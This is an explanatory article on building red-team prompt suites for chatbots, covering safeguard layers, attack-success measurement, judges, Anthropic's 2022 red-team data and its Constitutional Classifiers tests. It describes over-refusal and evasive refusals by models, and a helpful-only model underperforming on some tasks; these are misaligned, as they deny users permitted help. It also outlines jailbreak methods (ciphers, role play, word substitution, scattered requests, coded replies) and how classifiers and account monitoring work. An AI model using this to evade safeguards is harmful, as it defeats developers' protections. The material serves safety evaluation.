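# Designing red-team prompt suites that test AI systems with and without safeguards and record successful and failed attacks

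## What a red-team prompt suite tests and records

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find out when it does something it should refuse to do. The name comes from military war games, in which a red team thought like the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Computer security adopted the practice by staging break-ins, and AI developers adopted it from computer security (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*). To attack a chatbot, testers mostly type requests for help with fraud, weapons or harassment, first plainly and then in disguise, and read the replies. A red-team prompt suite is a fixed set of such requests, so testers can try the same ones on different systems, or on the same system a month later.

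A seed prompt is a plainly worded harmful request. An attack is a change to the seed prompt, or to material the system reads, meant to get past the safeguards. It is called a jailbreak if the user makes the change, and a prompt injection if someone hides it in a web page or an email that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) will read. A trial is one prompt sent once to one system, together with the response and a verdict on it. The verdict comes from a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. An attack succeeds if the system produces the forbidden behaviour and fails otherwise.

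### Finding a problem and measuring it

Red teaming can mean finding a problem or measuring how often it occurs. To find a problem, a tester tries attacks until the system fails, and a single transcript is enough to show that it can. Measuring how often it fails takes many trials under fixed conditions. Red teaming was traditionally a search for problems, but testers increasingly use it to produce numbers, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of goals or trials that a judge marks as successful. This rate is meaningless without the number of attempts made at each goal. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets and found that whether they framed the work as exploration or as classification depended on their discipline.

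Microsoft separates red teaming from measurement. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents eight lessons from the company's red team, one of which is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark puts known questions to many models, while red teamers look for harms that nobody has listed yet in one particular product. Another lesson is that harms such as offensive or dangerous content are common but hard to measure. Model output is partly random, so a tester who gets one harmful reply does not know how likely the same prompt is to produce another. Microsoft's guide for outside developers, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, also warns readers not to take specific examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is. Within Microsoft, the red team passes the issues it finds to a separate measurement team.

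Some of the other lessons affect what goes into a suite. Attackers can break a model without doing calculations on its internals, so a suite made only of mathematically optimised attacks would miss much of what real people try. Automation helps to cover more ground, but human judgement remains crucial, and the work of securing a system is never finished.

A suite measures harms that someone must first find. The guide recommends starting with open-ended manual testing, then listing the harms found, and only then measuring them systematically. Without systematic measurement, what testers learned tends to be lost. According to *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), red teaming is often episodic, meaning that a team finds a serious weakness in one version of a system and nobody tests the next version in the same way.

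Results from fixed prompts depend on how the prompts were chosen, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI built the set using attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than the new one, which OpenAI says is expected. It also warns that the results do not represent ordinary traffic. A suite measures how often its own prompts work, and that figure alone can't be used to estimate the rate among the general public.

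### The layers of a deployed product

Chat products typically run a model with several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three: refusals learned in training, classifiers that run around the model, and detection and disruption of abuse afterwards. Most large products have similar layers, plus a system prompt. An unprotected setting has one or more of these layers removed, and what removal involves depends on the layer.

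Testers cannot turn off refusal training because it is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. To test without it, they need what developers call a helpful-only version of the model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Expert red teamers used an early helpful-only version for the chemical and biological tests in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did not directly compare this version's performance with the final model's, though it expected the two to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of tasks.

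The system prompt is text that a product's operator places before every conversation. Testers remove it by calling the model directly without that text. Removing it can change the results a good deal. Anthropic found that its new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and fixed much of the problem by rewriting the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai. A test without that prompt would presumably still find the weakness.

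An input filter checks the request before the model acts on it, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT's image generator, checking all text and images that go in as well as the finished picture. Every request reaches the model if the input filter is off, and testers see whatever the model produces if the output filter is off.

Account monitoring mostly happens after the system has replied. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe one method, in which Anthropic's Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after responding. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Such monitoring doesn't change the reply in a single trial, so a suite that checks only replies will not detect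 it. It can still affect a longer test, because OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, which could plausibly include an account that sends thousands of harmful prompts. Testers therefore need to know whether their account is exempt. If it isn't, refusals may become stricter partway through the test.

Five layers, each on or off, give 2⁵ = 32 possible configurations. In 31 of them at least one layer is off, so calling a system "unprotected" doesn't specify which safeguards were missing. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the production safeguards but with refusal training in place, and notes that the tests measure only one layer. Anthropic's card includes two unprotected settings. Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "without safeguards", has the same weights as the public Fable 5 but with certain safeguards lifted. The helpful-only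 version also lacks the refusal training. A high success rate means something different in each case. Microsoft asks testers to report which endpoint (point of access to the system) they tested, and the report should also list the layers removed.

### Attack absent or present, safeguards off or on

Chouldechova and colleagues supply notation that makes the basic comparison exact. Let P be a seed prompt, τ a transformation of it, and L a system with configuration φ. The system's response is L(τ(P); φ). A judge J then compares that response with the original seed prompt and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one:

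J(L(τ(P); φ); P)

The judge uses P rather than the disguised version because it must decide whether the attacker got what the plain request asked for. If τ leaves the prompt unchanged, there is no attack. Two choices of τ and two of φ give four cells.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | Shows whether the model will and can do what the seed prompt asks. Without this cell, testers cannot tell a safe system from an incapable one. | Shows whether the safeguards stop a plain request. Without this cell, testers may credit an attack with answers that the system gives to anybody. |
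| **Attack** | Shows what the attack achieves when the safeguards are out of the way. Without this cell, testers may credit the safeguards with stopping an attack that never worked. | Shows what an attacker would get from the real product. Without this cell, testers know nothing about the product under attack. |

Testing only with safeguards on can make them look more effective against attacks than they are. In an invented example, testers send 100 seed prompts once to each cell, and "off" means a helpful-only model with no filters. With safeguards on, 2 plain prompts and 20 attacks succeed. With safeguards off, 90 plain prompts and 30 attacks succeed. The safeguards therefore account for the drop from 30 successful attacks to 20, not for all 80 failures on the protected product. The 90 plain successes show that the model can do most of the tasks, so the attack itself ruins most of the requests,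 perhaps by garbling them.

Each additional unprotected setting adds a column. Nobody needs all 32 columns, but a developer who wants to know what the output filter contributes has to test the system with only that filter removed.

### Why an attack fails

The cells contain counts of successes, and everything else goes down as a zero. Those zeros can have very different causes. Chouldechova and colleagues, making another point, mention a deliberately absurd safety rule under which a response is bad if it contains the word "hibiscus". The flower will do for a harmless example. Imagine a quiz company whose chatbot must not reveal that Hawaii's state flower is a hibiscus, and an attacker who asks for it in cipher. The tester's sheet shows a failed attack. Any of the following could have happened:

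1. The input filter recognised the question and blocked it, and the model never received it.
2. The model decoded the question and refused.
3. The model answered "hibiscus", and the output filter withheld the reply.
4. The model could not decode the cipher and replied with something irrelevant.
5. The model decoded the question but lacked the knowledge, and answered "orchid".
6. The model gave the flower's Hawaiian name, ma'o hau hele, and a judge that searches for the word "hibiscus" recorded a failure.

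The secret got out once, and another time only the output filter kept it in, but six zeros in a row would make the product look robust. Twice, the product was safe because the model wasn't capable enough to carry out the attack, which may change with the next model. The company would also respond differently to each result, by retraining the model, keeping the filter or replacing the judge.

These causes occur in practice. Microsoft's red team calls a small model "capability constrained" when it cannot understand an encoded request that a larger model would understand and might obey. The lack of a refusal is also a poor sign that a model complied. In an experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a classifier labelled refusal and harm separately. When the researchers gave the model no opening words to continue from, the classifier labelled 62% of the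 non-refusing replies to unsafe prompts as harmful and the other 38% as not harmful.

Automated judges can both miss successful attacks and count refusals as successes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges. The judges agreed on 928 and split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as successes. One judge, OpenAI's moderation classifier, flagged 34 replies from one model that the annotator had not marked as successes. A keyword check identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is hard to defend under any definition.

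A tester needs more than the response text to tell the causes apart. When a classifier on Fable 5 fires in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead and the user is notified. Through the programming interface, the request is blocked by default and the tester receives a category of reason. A tester who saves only the answer from the app may attribute another model's words to Fable 5. An earlier safeguard could also easily have led a tester to put a weak answer down to missing knowledge. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's original wording, which described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed this safeguard to a switch of model.

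One cause of a failed attack can also hide another. If the input filter blocks a prompt, the trial doesn't show how the model would have responded, and testers can find out only by running the prompt with that filter off.

### Why a suite needs harmless prompts

A suite made only of harmful prompts cannot detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, in wording that resembles a request to hurt an animal.

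Current products face this trade-off. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it had not yet built a more precise classifier and wanted to release the model for other work. A suite containing only harmful biology prompts would have made that configuration look excellent, even though it also blocked people asking about their lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier in August 2026 cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Refusal training can create the same trade-off. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

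The harmless prompts have to resemble harmful ones, or every system will pass. XSTest, a widely used set, combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them. But *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run of 7,664 prompts from ten public suites on six models, in which the models answered nearly all of the harmless prompts in the classic over-refusal sets. Those sets therefore no longer do much to distinguish one model from another.

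It also helps to run some harmless prompts through the attacks. If the quiz company's chatbot is asked in cipher for the capital of Hawaii and answers "Honolulu", it can read the cipher, so its failure to name the flower has another cause. If the input filter blocks that question too, the filter is probably reacting to the cipher and not to the secret.

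## Anthropic's 2022 collection of successful and failed attacks

In August 2022 Anthropic released the transcripts of 38,961 successful and failed attempts to make a chatbot behave badly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how they were collected. The researchers tested four kinds of model, one without safeguards and three with different safeguards, each at three sizes. The models are long obsolete and their results are no guide to current products, but people who build prompt suites still face most of the same problems.

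### How the study worked

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They each talked to an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried to get it to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. Anthropic gave them a short list of example topics but let them choose their own. The software assigned models at random and did not reveal which one was answering.

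At every turn, the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Attackers therefore had two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and Anthropic got pairs of replies with a human judgment of which was more harmful. At the end, the attacker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

The rating covers a whole conversation, so success rates are much higher than they would be for single replies. If a model gives a harmful reply 5% of the time, independently each time, an attacker who sees eight replies in four turns has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of getting at least one harmful reply.

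The plain model had no safeguard. It was a general language model with one example conversation placed before the user's text to make it act like a chatbot. The prompted model had fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The other two safeguards relied on the attackers' choices between replies. Anthropic trained a separate model to predict which reply attackers would find less harmful. This model gives each reply a harmlessness score, which is lower for more harmful replies. In rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, and the attacker saw only the two that the scoring model ranked least harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Anthropic trained the prompted model further to write replies that scored well. Rejection sampling requires extra computation every time the model answers, whereas RLHF requires it during training.

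| Model | Conversations at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters | Attackers' own ratings | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | Baseline | Flat as size grows |
| Prompted | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | No discernible difference from plain | Flat, and close to plain |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | Hardest to attack | Flat, and hardest to attack |
| RLHF | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as size grows; level with rejection sampling at the largest size |

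The largest prompted model received so many attacks because the scoring model needed them as training data.

### Which models resisted, and how

Rejection sampling was the best defence, but Ganguli and colleagues thought that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. The attackers in Ganguli and colleagues' study had no set of harmless questions to ask, so their ratings could not be used to measure how evasiveness affected ordinary users.

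The main finding about size, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, holds only for the harmlessness score. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The score came from the same scoring model that Anthropic had used to train the RLHF models, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected these models to do well on it by design. Larger RLHF models may have become safer, or they may only have become better at getting high scores from that scoring model. The attackers' ratings are noisy, so they don't refute the trend, but testing a safeguard requires a judge that wasn't used to build it.

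No safeguard was complete. Both rejection sampling and RLHF lowered the average harmfulness of replies, and both still produced many harmful ones.

### What the failed attacks made possible

Anyone can calculate a success rate from the collection because it includes failed attacks. Ganguli and colleagues found that roughly 35% of attacks succeeded, based on the attackers' ratings. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) counted 8,934 successes and 30,027 failures in the same data, a success rate of 23%. The difference is probably due to the cut-off. Harandizadeh and colleagues describe a successful attack as one rated 4, while Ganguli and colleagues also counted a 3 when they compared raters. The release includes the original ratings, so readers can choose their own cut-off.

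Harandizadeh and colleagues also sorted 24,017 of the conversations into three broad topics. The rates below follow from their counts.

| Topic | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 12,397 | 3,498 | 28% |
| Discrimination and hateful content | 9,907 | 2,128 | 21% |
| Information hazards (private or dangerous information) | 1,713 | 309 | 18% |

Anthropic's 2022 collection contains eleven times as many successful attacks for malicious uses as for information hazards, but malicious uses succeeded only about 1.6 times as often per attempt. Most of the difference in the raw counts comes from what the attackers chose to try. If Anthropic had published only the successes, readers couldn't have calculated these rates and might have concluded that the models guarded information very well.

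Recording only successful attacks would have distorted the comparison between safeguards even more. The largest prompted model received about twelve and a half times as many attacks as the largest plain model, and attackers rated their success against the two about equally. A collection of successes would therefore have contained about twelve times as many from the prompted model, and the fourteen examples in its prompt would have appeared to make it much easier to attack.

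Failed attacks are also useful for training and testing classifiers, which need examples of acceptable behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. Bai and colleagues tested whether a language model can recognise harm using 254 conversations, half of them harmful and half, drawn from failed attacks, not. They used only conversations that the attacker and an independent reviewer had both placed at the same end of the scale. The pairs of replies from failed attacks are useful too, because the attacker marks one reply as worse than the other even when neither is harmful.

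Later researchers can also use the transcripts to study, to a limited extent, why attacks failed. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a related Anthropic dataset, also from red teaming, in which crowdworkers chose the less harmful of two replies. They read about 4,200 of the preferred conversations. Only 11.8% contained a proper refusal or a helpful explanation of the danger. In 44.5% the model failed to perform, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and the other 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. These figures don't apply directly to the 38,961 attacks, but they suggest that many attacks on models of that era failed more because the model was incompetent than because it was safe.

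For rejection sampling, the released fields include the conversation but not the fourteen replies that the scoring model discarded at each turn, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguard blocked anything dangerous.

### Free-form attackers and fixed prompts

Attackers in the study wrote their own prompts and adapted them to the model's replies, so the four kinds of model faced different attacks. Random assignment evens out these differences on average, but it could not have covered all four kinds from the start, because rejection sampling and RLHF needed a scoring model that Anthropic built from earlier attacks. Collection ran from November 2021 to June 2022, and the workers and their habits may well have changed in that time.

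The mix of topics differed between models. In the counts by Harandizadeh and colleagues, information hazards made up 10% of the sorted conversations with prompted models and under 2% of those with rejection sampling. Some of this difference may come from the sorting, which used whole transcripts, including the model's replies. The difference in mix matters little, because if every model had the same success rate on each topic, it would change the overall rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Differences within a topic, such as how clever or persistent the attackers were, could matter more.

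Ganguli and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically by controlling for each attacker's general effectiveness, the crowdwork platform, and how harmful the attacker's plan was, as judged from a short description written beforehand. Their main results held, but a plan written before the conversation can't capture how an attacker adapts during it. The direct remedy is to send every system the same seed prompts with and without the attack, as the later MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark does.

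Free-form attackers also vary in how much effort they make. About 80% of the attacks came from around 50 people. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a more lopsided collection from Crucible, a site that hosts hacking challenges for language models. It covers 214,271 attempts, of which 1.97% succeeded. One user made 37,698 of the attempts, and the hardest challenge drew 55,201 attempts with almost no successes. Leaving out that challenge raises the overall success rate to about 2.6%, even though no system is any easier to attack.

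Fixed prompts can't adapt to a model's responses as human attackers can. Anthropic had earlier found, using a fixed set of prompts, that the fourteen examples made its models noticeably less toxic, but the benefit disappeared against live attackers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the conversations. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of whether models put higher-ranking instructions first, also added a round with 127 people who could refine their attacks and earn a bounty for success. They made more attempts per task against the better-defended systems but still succeeded less often. This is stronger evidence for a defence than a low score on old prompts, but nobody can repeat exactly the same test on a later model.

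Researchers have since turned the free-form conversations into fixed prompts. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) lists all 38,961 items as a test set. The conversion can lose the harmful request, because an attacker may open with an innocent question and work up to the harmful one. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Meta's safety classifier from Anthropic's data. They kept only the first message of each conversation, generated new replies and had their own red team label everything again. The red team labelled 7,228 of the 13,997 prompts (52%) safe. A suite that treats the opening messages as harmful prompts is therefore likely to record many "failed attacks" in which the model correctly answered a harmless question.

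### Who decides whether an attack worked

Attackers graded their own work, so Anthropic had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the conversations, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model. Agreement was low. Ganguli and colleagues measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which compares the observed agreement P with the agreement Pₑ that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

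A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the five-point scale, the kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers together was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success (3 or 4) or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. If 35% of all verdicts were "success", two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agreed about 77% of the time, so a different rater would have changed the result on nearly a quarter of conversations.

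One problem is that Anthropic deliberately did not define "harmful", which it considered complex and subjective. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the same choice in the related dataset. Some workers asked about violent crimes and others asked what one might write in alphabet soup, but both types of question count equally in the data. The practice has persisted, and 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed gave no definition of harm.

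Clearer rules help annotators agree only to a limited extent. In *STAR*, a red-teaming project at Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) told attackers which written rule to make the model break. Two annotators explained their ratings, and a third arbitrated when the ratings were far apart. Agreement was still about 0.5 on a comparable measure. Some of the disagreement was informative. Annotators from the group under attack judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. A majority vote could easily hide that difference.

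Settling other disagreements takes expertise. Crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs and drugs, and Anthropic did not know whether the workers could tell a working answer from a made-up one. They may therefore have rated some confident but useless replies as successful attacks. Ganguli and colleagues proposed bringing in specialist organisations. Four years later, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the field still lacked standards for choosing annotators.

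### What the attackers never tried

The models were trained partly on computer code, but no attacker asked for malicious code. The released data also lacks attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, though Anthropic's own staff found that these could get harmful replies from the RLHF model. Failure rates calculated from the data therefore don't cover either kind of attack.

Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of the Anthropic conversations with conversations that real users of another chatbot had flagged as bad. Requests for help with malicious acts formed the largest cluster in the Anthropic sample, with 797 of 3,767 conversations, compared with 13 of the 3,165 flagged conversations. The largest cluster among the flagged conversations was advice and recommendations, with 954, compared with 20 in the Anthropic sample. The two sets should differ somewhat, because users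 flag a chatbot for being unhelpful as well as for being dangerous. Still, leaving attackers free to choose did not produce broad coverage. In their own study, Weidinger and colleagues let attackers pick their topic but randomly assigned the rule to break, how adversarial to be, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. This spread the attacks more evenly over the harms they had decided to study.

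## Anthropic's classifier tests, with the classifiers off and on

The workers in Anthropic's 2022 study wrote different attacks for each model, so differences between attackers could be mistaken for differences between safeguards. In a later test, the company sent the same attacks to one model with an added safeguard off and then on. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. They also paid people to attack a protected model, and Anthropic then opened one to the public for a week. The human tests exposed problems that the automated test missed.

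The safeguard is a pair of classifiers, one for the model's inputs and one for its outputs. It mainly targets universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single attack method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert who can't check the answers needs reliable help with most of them.

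### From written rules to classifiers

Anthropic starts with a list of plain-language rules, which it calls a constitution, describing the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A helpful-only model then writes requests covering all these categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing or rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and a helpful-only model invents new attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless requests and fine-tune a language model on the labelled data. To cover a new danger, they rewrite the rules and generate new data.

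The input classifier reads the request. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier sees only the reply and might not understand it. The output classifier works while the model is writing. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the product cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. If y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and t₁…t_T are its tokens, training minimises

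L = λ · L_NTP + Σₖ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…tₖ)), for k = 1 to T

BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises wrong predictions, so minimising the sum trains the classifier to recognise a harmful reply as early as possible. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions and stabilises training. During training, p gradually shifts from the current score to the highest score so far, because a product cannot reverse a decision to stop a reply.

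### The same attacks, off and on

For the automated test, the researchers applied combinations of jailbreak methods to ten questions about chemical weapons. They used known methods, others from their own red teaming, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, reports 10,000 synthetic prompts. The paper describes a held-out set of 5,681 prompts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data.

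Before the test, the researchers discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. If a remaining prompt failed in the test, the safeguards were therefore probably the reason. Because of this filtering, the 86% figure does not measure how often jailbreaks in general succeed against Claude.

With the classifiers off, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had its refusal training, which stopped 14% of the attacks; the other 86% succeeded. With the classifiers on, 4.4% succeeded, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past refusal training (1 − 4.4/86).

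The judge first used one model to turn coded replies into plain English, then a second to compare each reply with a list of topics from helpful-only answers. The reply had to cover at least a quarter of the topics, including two harmful ones. Further checks ruled out refusals and replies that didn't answer the original question.

The researchers measured over-refusal on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. With the classifiers on, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable among the minority of people who asked Claude about chemistry. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. Three alternatives, which used a general model with written instructions to act as a classifier, did worse on robustness, over-refusal and compute.

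Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most prompts in their own attack dataset while keeping refusals of harmless requests within set limits. This is a sensible way to configure a product, but the 4.4% may make the classifiers look slightly more effective than they are.

### The bug bounty

The bug bounty paid participants to report weaknesses in an earlier prototype over two months. Anthropic ran it with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that answered all ten earned up to $15,000, with less for fewer answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as an average helpful-only answer. For most of the programme, participants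 could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with half the detail of a helpful-only model, and none answered more than five in full detail. Participants could be paid for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to try for more.

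The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. Its resistance to attack is weak evidence of how robust the milder version in the automated test is.

The bounty showed how attackers respond to a judge. In most of the best reports, participants either rephrased the question until it looked harmless or got very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. People who aren't writing prompts to score well with a judge are unlikely to find this weakness.

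One report appeared to show a successful attack. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. An automated test that counts every flagged reply as blocked would have recorded those trials as failed attacks.

The questions also varied in difficulty. Four reports described successful attacks on the hardest question and more than thirty did on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have changed the result considerably.

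Afterwards the researchers replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against four configurations.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

About 84% of the prompts failed even against the helpful-only model, probably because participants changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The safeguards therefore account only for the drop in the success rate from 16% to 0.5%, which is still a large improvement.

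### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers meant to block chemical-weapons questions. The test had eight levels, each with one question. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort.

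Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days of the seven-day test. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because its user had fed parts of an answer to the model. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total. Successful methods included using ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

In the automated test, no single transformation got the model to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this to suggest protection against universal jailbreaks, but people found one within a week. A success rate of 4.4% doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists, because it could come from many unrelated attacks that each work occasionally or from one method that works every time, which is far more dangerous. Testers can distinguish the two by grouping results by method, but only for methods already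 in the suite.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the answer to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live product it could have updated them or investigated suspicious accounts.

The automated grader caused problems here too, refusing to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. The error is small, but a suite should record an ungraded trial as ungraded, not as a failed attack.

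### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version and two weaknesses in the old one. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble it. They could also get replies in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked the reply without the question. Such attacks can make the model's answers worse, to varying degrees. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another.

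The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. To save compute, they then tried a two-stage system, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the scores from the two stages.

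In the table, "serious weakness" means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Added computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
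| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The savings are clearer than the gain in robustness. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none if attempts were independent. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance is 48%, so the results don't show that the final system is harder to break than the two-stage one. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments after the exchange-classifier test.

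Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported for the old design. The new architecture can't account for most of that drop, because the Cunningham team's own version of the old design, with its thresholds set differently, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The test results also depend on who attacked. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

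### Every attack against every defence

Anthropic was testing its own product. Other researchers have tested many public defences, sending every attack to every defence and also to a model without one. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 attacks, nine defences and eleven models. Some methods need access to a model's internals and so don't work on every model. That left 1,662 combinations, including those without an attack or a defence, each tested with the same 100 harmful requests. The tests use single chat messages and don't cover agents.

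The table gives six of the results, averaged over attacks and models. "Newly successful" means that an attack failed without the defence and succeeded with it. The last column shows the change in the score on harmless multiple-choice questions.

| Defence | Models | Success without and with defence | Newly successful | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter (looks for listed phrases) | Hosted | 26.5% → 2.7% | 1.0% | −60.6 |
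| Back-translation (reconstructs the prompt) | Hosted | 26.5% → 4.6% | 1.1% | −78.5 |
| SmoothLLM (alters characters in copies of the prompt, then votes) | Hosted | 26.5% → 22.8% | 6.7% | −2.8 |
| PrimeGuard (assesses the request's risk first) | Open | 37.9% → 6.9% | 2.4% | −4.0 |
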